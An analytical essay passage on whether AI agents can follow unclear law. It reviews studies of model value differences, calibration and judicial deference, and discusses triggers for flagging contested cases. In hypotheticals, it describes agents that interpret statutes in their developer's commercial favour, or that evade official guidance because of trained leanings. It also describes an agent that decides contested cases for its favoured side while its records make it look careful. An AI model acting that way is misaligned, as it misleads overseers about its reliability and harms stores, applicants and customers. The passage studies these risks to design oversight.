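Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, studied conflicts between principles in training data. An annotator, either a person or a model, picks the better of two replies to the same message. Buyl and colleagues call the annotator's freedom in making that choice "alignment discretion" and model it on the debate between Hart and Dworkin about judges.

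They took 21 principles from a project in which Anthropic consulted members of the American public, and applied them to two public collections of such choices. For each pair of replies, OpenAI's GPT-4o decided whether each principle favoured one reply, the other, or neither. A pair shows consensus if at least one principle favours a reply and none favours the other. It shows conflict if principles favour different replies, and indifference if no principle favours either. Allowing indifference avoids the soup problem. About 15 to 20 percent of the pairs showed conflict, and the rest showed consensus or indifference.

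Buyl and colleagues call an annotator's choice arbitrary when the principles agree on which reply is better and the annotator picks the other, since nothing in the principles supports that choice. In one collection, human annotators chose arbitrarily in 28.9 percent of the cases where the principles agreed, and in the other, 14.4 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 9.3 and 6.9 percent, respectively.

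"Arbitrary" is too strong for some of these choices. The study counts a choice as arbitrary when the annotator had a good reason that isn't among the 21 principles, or understood a principle differently from GPT-4o. GPT-4o's own rate was below 1 percent, unsurprisingly, because the study compared its choices with its own reading of the principles. Mistral-7B, a smaller model, went against the consensus in 8 percent of cases in one collection and 59 percent in the other, where random choices would have given about 50 percent. A stable set of values is unlikely to produce a swing that large.

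Conflicts between principles reveal more about values, because the annotator's choice puts one principle above another. If an annotator chooses "reject cruelty" over "be helpful" in 80 of 100 conflicts, the "supremacy" of the first over the second is 0.8. Buyl and colleagues combined these figures into a ranking of all the principles, much as chess ratings combine the results of many games. They then compared annotators by the share of principle pairs that two annotators rank in opposite orders. If a person ranks safety first, helpfulness second and free speech third, and a model swaps only the first two, one of the three pairs is reversed and the discrepancy is 33 percent.

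In the collection about avoiding harm, the discrepancy with human annotators was about 35 percent for GPT-4o, 37 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 53 percent for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. The annotators' choices gave most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty. The three models, though made by competing companies, had similar priorities that differed from the annotators'. They generally placed supporting democracy, respecting human rights and respecting non-Western views near the top.

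This could be because the models share values or because they learned from similar text. GPT-4o decided what each principle favoured in every comparison, so any peculiarity in how it interpreted the principles affected all the rankings.

Training did not reliably pass on human priorities. Buyl and colleagues trained two reward models, which learn to predict human annotators' choices and then score another model's replies during its training. In the same collection, the reward models ranked the principles much as people did, with discrepancies of 14 and 21 percent. The researchers then used them to train two small language models, one of which, Llama-3 8B, had a discrepancy of 69 percent before this training and 71 percent after. The study measured the language models' discrepancies by asking each model to choose between replies, and a model's priorities might look different in replies it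 writes itself.

### Differences between developers

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for conflicts on a much larger scale. They randomly paired values from a list of 3,307 that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and used the pairs to generate more than 300,000 requests that a model cannot answer without favouring one value over another. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will "definitely" halve its computing costs.

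Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Claude 4 Opus then scored each answer on the request's two values, from 0 (strongly opposing the value) to 6 (strongly favouring it). Zhang and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each value and used the larger one as the measure of disagreement. If six answers scored 5 on a value and six scored 1, the standard deviation would be 2. At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most models diverged substantially on more than 70,000.

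For many groups of values, the models differed by company. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity, while OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency and technical excellence. Models from Google and xAI more often expressed emotional depth and critical thinking. Other values, such as business effectiveness, showed no clear pattern by company, although some individual models expressed a value 4.5 times as often as others.

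This is the best evidence from these studies that models bring stable leanings to questions their instructions leave open. Random variation in single answers would not produce a consistent difference between companies across thousands of requests. The patterns could still partly reflect how they were measured, since Claude 4 Opus labelled the values and was also one of the twelve models tested. Many of the differences also concern style. Knowing that a model prefers efficient answers to emotional ones would do little to help a regulator predict whether it would favour a store or its customer in a dispute about access to computers.

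Another part of the study is closer to legal interpretation. Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read the whole of OpenAI's detailed public specification of how its models should behave, then judged whether 5,000 replies complied with it. Each pair of models agreed on between 68 and 77 percent of the replies. Fleiss' kappa for the three models was 0.42, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

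A parent asked for a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and one reply provided it. The specification calls for factual accuracy. The o3 evaluator passed the reply because everything in it was true, but Claude 4 Sonnet faulted it as inaccurate because it left out well-established theories. Judges could disagree in the same way about whether an omission is misleading.

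Zhang and colleagues say that no evaluator was consistently strict or lenient, and in their examples each one's strictness changes with the context. Overall, though, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48 percent of the replies as non-compliant or ambiguous, while the other two each flagged about 36 percent. An agency that used Claude 4 Sonnet to check compliance would therefore have flagged about a third more replies than one applying the same text with either of the others.

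### Models in the place of federal judges

An experiment that changes only one feature of a case can show what caused a particular answer, which comparisons between models cannot. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, ran this kind of experiment with 31 US federal judges, who decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The researchers varied whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic. Each judge saw only one of the four versions.

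The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the defendant. The rates at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but not the defendant's character, so anyone auditing the decisions by reading the opinions would have missed what drove them.

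In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024), 91 students at elite American law schools decided the same case, with the opposite result. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, which decided as the students had.

| Who decided the appeal | Effect of precedent | Effect of sympathy |
|---|---|---|
| 31 federal judges | None detected | Strong |
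| 91 law students | Strong | None detected |
| GPT-4o | Strong | None detected |

Posner and Saran, who call GPT-4o a formalist judge, tried various prompts to make it decide more like the human judges, but none worked. Instructions easily reversed the broad and narrow readings that He and colleagues found, but did not make sympathy affect GPT-4o's decisions, so some leanings appear to be much more stable than others.

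This experiment is the best evidence for supporters of law-following AI. It held the legal question fixed and changed who would benefit, and the model's decisions followed the legal materials. But it involved one case, one model and one type of sympathy, and the case contained a precedent to follow. For the shopping agent at the store's login page, *Van Buren* and *Power Ventures* support opposite answers, and a formalist still has to decide which is closer.

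A habit of following precedent is also a leaning, even though it favours no particular person, because it puts predictability above fairness to the individual. Hart and Dworkin would both expect a judge to give reasons for doing that in a hard case. Posner raised a similar doubt in an April 2026 lecture, where he asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* He also argued that models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, which leave out what really moved the judges.

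The evidence on human judges is less settled than the table suggests. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and 50 minutes to decide it. Some judges worked under a rule and others under a standard. In a dispute about which state's law governs an accident, for example, a rule might select the state where the accident happened, while a standard might select the state with the closest connection to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions or that rules constrained judges more than standards did, and no sign that sympathy mattered. Judges may therefore respond to sympathy in some types of case but not in others.

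In a follow-up, Posner and his collaborators gave AI models a choice-of-law case of this kind. The human judges had reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors. The University of Chicago Law School reports that the models applied the governing law consistently and made no mistakes. They were as consistent under the standard as under the rule, although a standard leaves more discretion to whoever applies it.

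That result rules out noise as a major influence in this case. It is weaker evidence about values, because researchers can count mistakes only where they think the law has a correct answer. Where competent lawyers disagree, a perfectly consistent model could be weighing the interests the same way every time. Such a model would be predictable, but an agency that used it for every disability claim would apply one contestable view of "unable to work" to every applicant in the country. Human officials with different views would disagree, which would at least show that the phrase needed clarifying.

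### Political and commercial slant

Some models have favoured one political side when asked for advice. Zhang and colleagues gave models a request from an undecided voter who wanted to be told exactly whom to support in a presidential election, with one-sided reasons. GPT-4.1 recommended Joe Biden and xAI's Grok 4 recommended Kamala Harris, while most other models responded very differently. But a model that recommends a candidate will not necessarily read an election statute in that candidate's favour. GPT-4o's behaviour in the war crimes case shows a model can leave sympathy out of a legal decision.

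The home-school curriculum shows how hard it is to identify slant from a single judgment. A critic could say that Claude 4 Sonnet faulted the reply because the omissions suited a religious family, while a defender could say that the model would fault any curriculum that left out a central theory. The one judgment that Zhang and colleagues report is consistent with both explanations.

Commercial interests could also affect how models read the law. Judges have begun to consult models about the ordinary meaning of words, and a federal appellate judge asked one whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. *Judges Shouldn’t Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* (Curl, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) argues that private interests shape the models and make them unreliable on such questions. A company that sells shopping agents has much more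 at stake in the meaning of "without authorization" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act than in the meaning of "landscaping", and it may also have trained the model that interprets the statute. The model could learn a reading that favours the company without anyone intending it, for instance if its training rewarded it for completing purchases.

### A comparison that would isolate values

Researchers could test a model for slant by keeping the legal question the same and changing only which side benefits. Suppose a city forbids people to "obstruct" the entrance to a building, and protesters stand on the path outside, leaving a gap of one metre. In half of the cases they oppose abortion and the building is a clinic, and in the other half they oppose oil drilling and the building is an oil company's office. The ordinance doesn't mention what a protest is about, so the model's answer should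 be the same in both halves.

Researchers also need to measure noise. They could write a hundred versions of each case, with different names, street layouts and phrasing, and ask the same model about all of them. If the model finds obstruction in 70 of the clinic versions and 50 of the oil company versions, while changes of phrasing alone never shift either count by more than four, the gap is too large to be noise. A general habit of reading "obstruct" broadly would raise both counts equally, so it cannot explain the gap either. The remaining explanation is that the model responds to the cause or to the people involved.

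In a test of how models handle unclear rules, the two sides must differ only in ways that the law ignores. If one of two protests is at a clinic, a special statute might protect access to it, and a model that knew of the statute could treat the protests differently for a good legal reason. Insurance cases would make a poor test because courts often resolve ambiguity against the insurer, and criminal cases have a similar problem because the rule of lenity favours the defendant.

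A model could produce equal results and still have values of its own. If it gives more weight to free speech than to access to buildings, it might find no obstruction in either half. Swapping the protesters would not reveal that preference, because the preference helps both groups equally. To detect it, researchers would have to change how much each interest matters while keeping the legal test the same. For example, under an ordinance that defines obstruction only by the width of the gap, they could vary how urgently people need to enter the building. The preference is hardest to test under a standard such as "reasonable", which makes urgency legally relevant and requires whoever applies it to weigh the two interests.

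For the kettle-buying agent, the natural test would be to swap the companies, since Amazon also runs a shopping agent. Researchers could keep the login, password and notice forbidding agents the same, and change only which company runs the agent and which owns the store. They could ask models from several developers, including some that sell shopping agents, whether the access is lawful. If a model said yes more often when the agent was its own developer's, no doctrine of computer law would explain the difference.

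## Recognising that a case is unclear

Suppose a developer finds that its model interprets the anti-hacking statute in favour of the developer's own shopping agent. The developer could tell the agent not to rely on its own interpretation when the law is unclear, and instead to follow a regulator's guidance, predict a court's ruling, hold back or ask a person. Under any of these instructions, the agent still has to judge whether the law is unclear. It could avoid that judgment only by always refusing or always asking, and either would make it little use for shopping.

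A trigger is the test a system uses to decide whether a case is unclear enough to need special handling. If the system's values affect the trigger, they can determine the outcome of a case before any remedy for unclear law applies.

### Four steps at the login page

At the store's login page, the agent would first read the statute, which forbids access "without authorization". This could mean that the customer's permission is enough, or that the agent needs the store's permission too. The agent would then judge how strong each reading is, perhaps 60 percent for the first and 40 percent for the second. If its developer had told it to treat the law as unclear unless one reading reached 80 percent, it would flag the case.

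An agent can fail at the second step without any sign of it. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) contrasts a model's answer about the word "landscaping" with how a judge usually works, by going through competing definitions, weighing policy and justifying a choice. A model that thinks of only one definition will be certain of it, so no confidence threshold will catch the mistake. A developer can require the agent to write the best argument for each side. But language models can argue for almost anything, so the agent must still separate serious readings from silly ones at the third step, where a preference for one outcome could easily affect its judgment.

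### Law students who wanted one side to win

Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2010), in *Ambiguity about Ambiguity*, tested whether people's preferences affect whether they find a statute unclear. They asked nearly 1,000 law students about disputes over statutory wording. In one, a man had sold LSD on blotter paper. Federal law set a minimum sentence of five years for distributing more than one gram of a "mixture or substance" containing the drug. The LSD weighed 50 milligrams alone and five grams with the paper.

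The researchers asked about ambiguity in several ways and compared the answers with the students' policy preferences. They asked students for their own views, such as whether the statute was ambiguous or whether both readings were plausible. They also asked whether ordinary readers of English would agree about the meaning. Policy preferences strongly biased the students' answers about their own views, but not their answers about ordinary readers.

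Students who felt strongly about the outcome were much less likely to call the statute ambiguous. The researchers suggest that people asked for their own view check how sure they feel, and that wanting an outcome makes them surer of the reading that produces it. If models behave the same way, a trigger will fail most often where the model's values are strongest, because the model would refer the questions on which it has no leaning and decide the rest itself.

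In a follow-up study, *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation* (2011), Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani asked more than 1,500 law students which reading of a statute was better. In one case, a man had sold a pornographic film and said he had not known that a performer was under 18. When students gave their own view of the text's ordinary meaning, between 16 and 89 percent chose the defendant's reading, depending on which side they wanted to win. When students said what ordinary readers would think, the range was only 57 to 63 percent.

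The difference was smaller in other cases. Students rated their preference and which reading was better on four-point scales. Across the four cases the article reports in detail, each one-point difference in preference went with a difference of about 0.53 points in the student's own reading and about 0.21 points in the reading the student expected from ordinary people.

These correlations don't prove that preferences caused the readings. Some students may have read the statute first and then sided with whoever it seemed to favour. That alone would make their preferences correlate strongly with their own readings and weakly with other people's. The researchers told students to set the text aside when stating a preference, and the order of the questions made no difference, but neither fact rules this out. William Eskridge raised another doubt about the 2010 study, which *Univ of Chicago Professors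 and Judges Debate Ambiguity About Ambiguity* (2010) reprints. He thought asking which reading is "better" invites people to answer with their values.

Models may not share the students' habit. Researchers could test this by asking a model whether the word "obstruct" is ambiguous in each of the paired protest cases from the previous section. If the model answered yes more often for the clinic than for the oil company, or the reverse, its judgment of ambiguity would depend on the protesters' cause.

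### How unclear is unclear enough

Courts have the same difficulty. In *The Role of the Judiciary in Maintaining the Separation of Powers*, Kavanaugh (2018), then a federal appeals judge and now a Supreme Court justice, complained that "no definitive guide exists" for telling clear statutory language from ambiguous language. He thought too much depended on judges' instincts. In an earlier article, quoted in Blackman's *Kavanaugh* (2016), he had pointed out that a judge's first impression of clarity could determine whether she looked at a statute's legislative history, or whether she deferred to a government agency under the *Chevron* doctrine, which was still in force.

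*Clarity Doctrines* makes the same criticism of other rules that depend on clarity, including lenity and the immunity of officials from some lawsuits. Courts use similar words for clarity in all these rules but have never explained how clear a legal view must be. Frank Easterbrook, another appeals judge, wrote in 1988 that "There is no metric for clarity", a remark quoted in *How Clear is “Clear”?*.

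Two judges can agree on how likely a reading of a statute is to be right and still disagree about whether the statute is ambiguous. If both think the government's reading is 70 percent likely to be right, a judge who calls a text clear at 60 percent will find it clear, while one who requires 90 percent will find it ambiguous. A developer can reduce this inconsistency by choosing one threshold for every copy of its agent and publishing it. The agent still has to estimate the probability, and it may do that badly.

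Kavanaugh suggested giving less weight to the yes-or-no question of whether a law is ambiguous. An agent could follow that advice by mentioning slight doubts to its customer in passing and stopping to ask about serious ones. Misjudging a borderline case would then do less damage. But the agent must either log in or not, so it still needs a threshold of doubt for deciding which to do.

Philosophers have a more basic objection, which Capps's critics raised against his closure rule, that the border of the borderline zone is itself vague. This is usually called higher-order vagueness. Take the ban on "excessive noise" after ten at night, and suppose a neighbour turns down an electric piano one notch at a time. The piano clearly breaks the rule at full volume but not at the lowest setting, and competent lawyers would disagree about somewhere in between. Yet no particular notch marks the point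 where a clear breach becomes a doubtful one, and lawyers who agree that the middle is contested may disagree about where it starts.

A developer might add a second trigger for when it is unclear whether a case is unclear, but that trigger would also have a vague border, as would a third. In practice the developer has to pick a cutoff somewhere, as legislatures do when they set a voting age. Few people think that choosing 18 over 19 makes the voting rule useless. But nobody can find the right cutoff by reading the noise ordinance more closely, so the developer has to choose it by deciding which mistakes would be worse.

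### Asking a model how sure it is

The simplest way to flag unclear cases is to use the AI system's stated confidence. The system gives its reading of the law with a percentage for how sure it is, and the developer's rule flags any reading below, say, 80 percent. This works only if the system is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that it is right about 80 percent of the time when it claims to be 80 percent sure.

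In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered study across many kinds of task, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average, as people's does. Choosing the most capable model may not avoid this overconfidence. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 leading models 200 multiple-choice questions, none of them about law. They graded each answer with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. A model that gets half its answers right and always states 90 percent confidence averages 0.41, while an equally accurate model that states 50 percent averages 0.25. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models scored worse than a system that guesses at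 random and reports its actual chance of being right.

Evidence from legal tasks is mixed. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) tested nine models on finding where French court decisions rely on a legal rule without citing it. The models were no less confident about passages on which legal experts disagreed. Among passages without a citation, a system trained on labelled examples wrongly reported one in 14.3 percent of those the experts had disagreed about and 8.4 percent of those they had agreed about. Its calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.30 on the disputed passages and 0.15 on the others.

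Part of that gap may come from how the study marked answers. If two experts read a passage differently, the study may mark an answer wrong even though a competent lawyer gave it. But an agent that relied on its own confidence would have had no warning that experts disagreed.

*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) provides evidence to the contrary. Three people and several models answered questions about the legal philosophy in court opinions and dissents, and all could choose "Unknown/Hard to Say". The less the three people agreed, the less certain the models were. For most models, the most common mismatch was that the model chose "Hard to Say" and a person picked a side. A trigger built on those answers would have caught many disputed questions, but it would also have flagged some that people were willing to answer. However, models may hedge more readily when characterising a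 judge's philosophy than when applying a statute.

An option to abstain does not always make models cautious. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, used excerpts from US court opinions in which a judge cites an earlier case and summarises its holding, the point of law it decided. The models had to pick the missing holding from five candidates or choose "none of these". In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir had replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case. Six ordinary language models still picked a wrong holding in 38 to 86 percent of those items.

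Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option and write no text. They picked a wrong holding in 30 to 61 percent of the same items, but their probabilities were still informative. Between an item with a correct holding and one without, they gave "none of these" a higher probability for the item without one 73 to 89 percent of the time. These results concern missing authority, where "none of these" is the correct answer. A model could learn to spot missing authority without getting better at noticing that lawyers disagree.

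Even perfect calibration would leave a problem in penumbral cases, because calibration compares confidence with correct answers, and if the law is indeterminate, no answer is correct until a court supplies one. A model's confidence may also be 50 percent because it lacks information about a settled rule, in which case more research would help and a human decision would be unnecessary.

### Asking again, and asking other models

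Repeated sampling does not rely on the model's description of its own confidence. The developer puts the same question to the model 20 times, and if it answers yes 14 times and no six times, the test flags the case as unclear. This detects unstable answers but misses a leaning strong enough to produce the same answer every time. In the choice-of-law case that Posner and his collaborators gave to models, such a test would probably have treated the standard as no less clear than the rule.

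A developer can make this test harder by also varying the arguments. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) measures how a model acting as judge changes its answers to hard legal questions when other models argue for different sides. An agent could flag any question on which good arguments change its answer. But a model that is easily persuaded would flag settled law, and one that rarely changes its answers would flag almost nothing.

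Using several models from different companies should reveal leanings that only one of them has. He and colleagues treat disagreement across such a panel as a sign that a rule is ambiguous, and their entropy measure could serve as a trigger. The models often disagreed on the vague principles in their study. By contrast, *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that on legal tasks people disagreed with each other much more than models did, and that the models' answers converged across model families, settings and prompts. If so, a case could divide lawyers evenly while every model on the panel gave the same answer. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that a case is clear, while disagreement is better evidence that it is unclear.

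### A hundred cases

In an invented example, an agent handles 100 cases, of which 20 are contested and 80 are clear. Its trigger for flagging contested cases misses a quarter of them and wrongly flags a tenth of the clear ones. It therefore flags 23 cases, 15 of them contested. The agent decides the other five contested cases unaided, and eight clear cases are delayed unnecessarily.

The developer can move the threshold. If the agent flags a case only when its doubt is severe, it delays fewer clear cases and misses more contested ones. If it also flags cases when its doubt is slight, the reverse happens. The figures for the other two settings are also invented.

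| Threshold | Contested cases decided unaided | Clear cases held up | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe doubt only | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Original setting | 5 | 8 | 23 |
| Slight doubt | 2 | 24 | 42 |

The best setting depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a contested case is no worse than holding up a clear one, the developer can add the two columns, and flagging only severe doubt makes the fewest errors, with 12 against 13 for the original setting and 26 for flagging slight doubts. If a miss is three times as bad, the original setting is best, with a weighted total of 23 against 32 for flagging only severe doubt and 30 for flagging slight doubts. If a miss is ten times as bad, the agent should flag slight doubts, which gives a total of 44 against 58 for the original setting and 102 for flagging only severe doubt.

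No statute gives the ratio, and it varies with the task. An agent that holds up a clear purchase delays its customer by a few minutes, while one that wrongly treats the store's objection as irrelevant overrides the store's control of its computers. With disability claims, holding up a clear case may leave someone without money for weeks. Choosing the ratio means weighing these people's interests, so setting the threshold involves a value judgment. A developer or regulator can make that judgment in advance and publish it, as with the closure rules discussed earlier. The judgment returns to the AI only if the AI sets its own threshold.

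The proportion of contested cases matters too. If an agent handles 1,000 routine purchases and only 20 raise a contested question, a trigger with the original error rates flags 15 of those 20 and 98 of the 980 clear ones. Most of the flags are false alarms, so a human reviewer may learn to approve flagged purchases without checking them.

Demir measured a similar trade-off. Working alone, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a wrong holding in 18.4 percent of items and answered "none of these" although the right holding was available in 3.0 percent. When Demir accepted its answer only if a decision model from Perplexity gave the same one, wrong holdings fell to 9.4 percent, but unnecessary reviews rose to 12.7 percent. If a wrong citation counted ten times as much as an unnecessary review, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of all items to a person. Demir argues that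 the lawyer or firm using such a tool, not its vendor, should choose the setting, because the harm of a wrong citation varies with the user, the case and the court. That is sensible for legal research but less convincing for a shopping agent, whose mistakes can also harm the store, which has no say in the customer's settings.

An error count doesn't show which contested cases the agent misses. If the five it misses are random, its leanings do limited harm. But if the agent resembles the law students, it will miss the five where it most strongly favours one side, and it will decide most of them for that side. It would still look careful, because its records would show that it correctly passed on the other 15 contested cases.

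### Predicting whether people would disagree

A supporter of law-following AI can reply that the developer should ask the agent how many of 100 competent lawyers would reject its reading, rather than how sure it is. The agent would flag the case if its estimate was 20 or more. This fits the definition of a clear case, which depends on agreement among lawyers. The question also resembles the one that kept the students' preferences from affecting their judgments of ambiguity.

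Other people can also check the estimate. An auditor can ask 100 lawyers the question and count their answers. Old appeals provide a cheaper test. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* treats a dissenting opinion as evidence that competent experts disagreed, so an auditor could remove the opinions from past cases and see whether the agent predicts which cases divided the judges. Dissents are an imperfect marker, since a judge with doubts may still join the majority, but there are many of them and the agent's developer did not write them. If the agent's values distorted its estimates, its errors would fall in one direction.

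The student experiments support this reply less than they first seem to. The benefit appeared when students thought about ordinary readers, but when Farnsworth and colleagues asked students in 2011 to predict what a court would decide, the predictions followed the students' preferences. The researchers suggest that people imagine a judge as an idealised figure who shares their good sense, and an ordinary reader as someone a little duller than themselves. "Competent lawyers" seem closer to the judge, so asking what they would think may not bring the same benefit.

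Asking about ordinary readers would avoid that bias but measure the wrong thing, because people without legal training can agree about a sentence that lawyers know to be doubtful. In *Univ of Chicago Professors and Judges Debate Ambiguity About Ambiguity*, Easterbrook commented on the LSD case and noted that the judges knew parts of the statute that the students had not seen. Even with that context, every judge on his court and every Supreme Court justice thought the text ambiguous, and he was surprised that so many first-year students found it clear.

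Disagreement is also not enough to make a text ambiguous, as Garner insists in *Ambiguity in Law*. The two sides in a lawsuit nearly always disagree, and one of them may have a hopeless case. An agent that counted every objection would flag settled law as unclear whenever a party could afford to contest it. The agent therefore has to exclude unreasonable objections, and its own view of what is reasonable can affect which ones it counts.

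Predicted disagreement among lawyers is still the better trigger for treating a case as unclear, mainly because outsiders can correct the prediction. Its reliability depends on how much real disagreement the agent has to learn from. The Amazon dispute provides good evidence, since a district judge and an appeals court reached opposite results about the same shopping assistant within five months. An agent doing something that nobody has yet litigated has no such evidence, so it must guess both whether lawyers would disagree and what they would argue.

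## Deferring to an authority's reading of the law

When an agent flags a case as unclear, its developer may prefer that it not interpret the law at all. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that an agent relying on its own legal reasoning could reach "radically unorthodox" conclusions and threaten the stability of the legal order by acting on them. Under a deference rule, the agent adopts a named authority's reading instead of its own. If the rule works, the authority makes the value judgment and the agent only reports it.

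### From the authority to the answer

The agent that decides disability claims might have a deference rule that names the welfare department as the authority on what "unable to work" means. The applicant can work two hours a day from her bed. The agent confirms that this question belongs to the department and finds the department's reading, under which people are unable to work if they cannot manage 20 hours a week. It checks that the guidance covers work done at home and that the department had the power to issue it, then adopts the reading. The applicant can manage 14 hours at most, so she qualifies, and the agent never has to consider how generous the benefit should be.

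Real cases are seldom so tidy, and judgment can enter at each step.

1. *Identifying the authority.* If a medical board has the final say on illness and the department on employment, the agent must decide which kind of question this is.
2. *Finding the reading.* The department's manual may say 20 hours and a later letter from its lawyers 10. The agent must decide which of them states the department's position.
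3. *Checking coverage and power.* Guidance written for factory workers may not settle whether answering emails from bed counts as work. The statute may also give the department no power to set a limit in hours.
4. *Adopting the reading.* This takes no further legal judgment. But an agent whose training favours strict limits on benefits could go back to an earlier step and find a reason why the guidance does not apply.

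Joseph Raz's account of authority explains why the tidy example works. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he discusses two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. The arbitrator weighs the reasons on each side, and the two people then follow the ruling instead of acting on their own view of those reasons. They can do this only if they can tell what the ruling is without weighing the reasons again. If the arbitrator told them to "do what is fair", they would have to decide for themselves what fairness requires.

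The 20-hour guidance passes Raz's test because the agent can apply it by counting hours. Guidance that counted people as unable to work when nobody could "reasonably expect" them to work would fail, because the agent would have to decide what is reasonable. Official readings of vague statutes are often vague too, and deferring to a vague reading does little to spare the agent such decisions.

Raz thought that someone should normally accept an authority if following it would help her act on the reasons that already apply to her better than relying on her own judgment would. By that standard, an agent would have little reason to defer to regulators if it interpreted statutes better than any of them. Supporters of law-following AI could still want such an agent to defer, because they care about who makes the judgment as well as whether it is right.

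### *Chevron*, *Skidmore* and *Loper Bright*

US courts followed a deference rule of this kind for forty years. In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the Supreme Court considered a law that required a permit for new "stationary sources" of air pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let states treat a whole factory as one source, so a company could add a dirty boiler without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. Environmentalists argued that each boiler was a source.

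The Court upheld the EPA's reading and set out two steps for such cases. A court first asks whether Congress has directly answered the question and, if so, enforces that answer. If the statute is silent or ambiguous, the court accepts any reasonable reading from the agency, even one the court would not have chosen itself. The Court reasoned in part that filling a gap in a statute often takes a policy choice, and that agencies answer to an elected president while judges answer to no voters.

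Under the weaker form of deference from *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), a court keeps the final say but gives an agency's reading more weight if the agency reasoned thoroughly and has been consistent. On Raz's account this is closer to taking expert advice than to obeying an authority, because the court still weighs the arguments itself. An AI agent told to give a regulator's view "appropriate weight" would keep most of its discretion.

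In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference and told judges to find the best reading of a statute themselves. An agency's view may "inform the judgment of the Judiciary" (quoted in *Deference Realities*, 2026) but may not replace it. The Court accepted, however, that Congress can give an agency the power to fill in a standard. Judges then check mainly that the agency has stayed within that power.

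The Court's reasoning against judicial deference in *Loper Bright* does not extend to AI agents. It relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires courts to decide questions of law, and no statute gives an AI agent that job. Companies routinely follow a regulator's guidance without asking whether it is the best reading of the law. The decision does make that practice less safe, since a court may now reject a reasonable reading that *Chevron* would have protected.

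### Whether deference kept judges' politics out

*Chevron* is a rare test of whether a deference rule can stop interpreters' own preferences from affecting results. Miles and Sunstein (2006), in *Do Judges Make Regulatory Policy?*, concluded that *Chevron* had largely failed to do this. They examined 69 Supreme Court decisions that applied *Chevron*, and 253 appeals-court opinions about the EPA and the National Labor Relations Board, two agencies whose decisions often divide the political parties. They counted an agency decision as liberal if, for example, an industry group had challenged it.

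In 680 appeals-court votes under *Chevron*, Democratic appointees upheld liberal agency decisions 14 percentage points more often than Republican appointees did, and upheld other decisions 19 points less often. Deference had not removed the influence of the judges' politics. It may have reduced that influence, but the appeals-court analysis left out cases decided without *Chevron*, so it can't be used to test this.

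The Supreme Court data included 15 decisions in which the Court did not apply *Chevron*. The four most liberal justices favoured liberal agency decisions over others by 27 points when the Court applied *Chevron* and by 23 points when it did not. The three most conservative justices favoured the other decisions over liberal ones, by 30 points with *Chevron* and 37 without. Miles and Sunstein caution against drawing causal conclusions from so few cases, especially because the justices had some choice about when to apply *Chevron*.

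*Administrative Law's Political Dynamics* (Barnett, Boyd and Walker, 2018) makes a much larger comparison, using 1,613 agency readings that federal appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013. The courts reviewed about 72 percent of them under *Chevron*. The paper uses a statistical model to estimate how often the most liberal and most conservative panels of judges would accept a reading.

| Agency's reading | Standard the court used | Most liberal panels accept | Most conservative panels accept | Gap in points |
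|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Weaker or no deference | 81% | 18% | 63 |
| Liberal | *Chevron* | 91% | 66% | 25 |
| Conservative | Weaker or no deference | 24% | 60% | 36 |
| Conservative | *Chevron* | 51% | 74% | 23 |

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found a substantial political gap under *Chevron*, and Barnett and colleagues also found evidence that the gap was wider without it.

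How much of the narrowing *Chevron* caused is less certain. When the agency's reading was conservative, liberal panels were up to 16 points less likely than conservative ones to apply *Chevron*. If they avoided it in the cases where they most wanted to rule against the agency, *Chevron* cases would look less political than they were. Barnett and colleagues found no such pattern for liberal readings, which makes the fall from 63 to 25 points more convincing. However, only about 130 liberal readings came before panels that did not use *Chevron*. The model's term for whether *Chevron* weakened the effect of ideology was not statistically significant, but the researchers argue that this term alone is the wrong test in a model of this kind.

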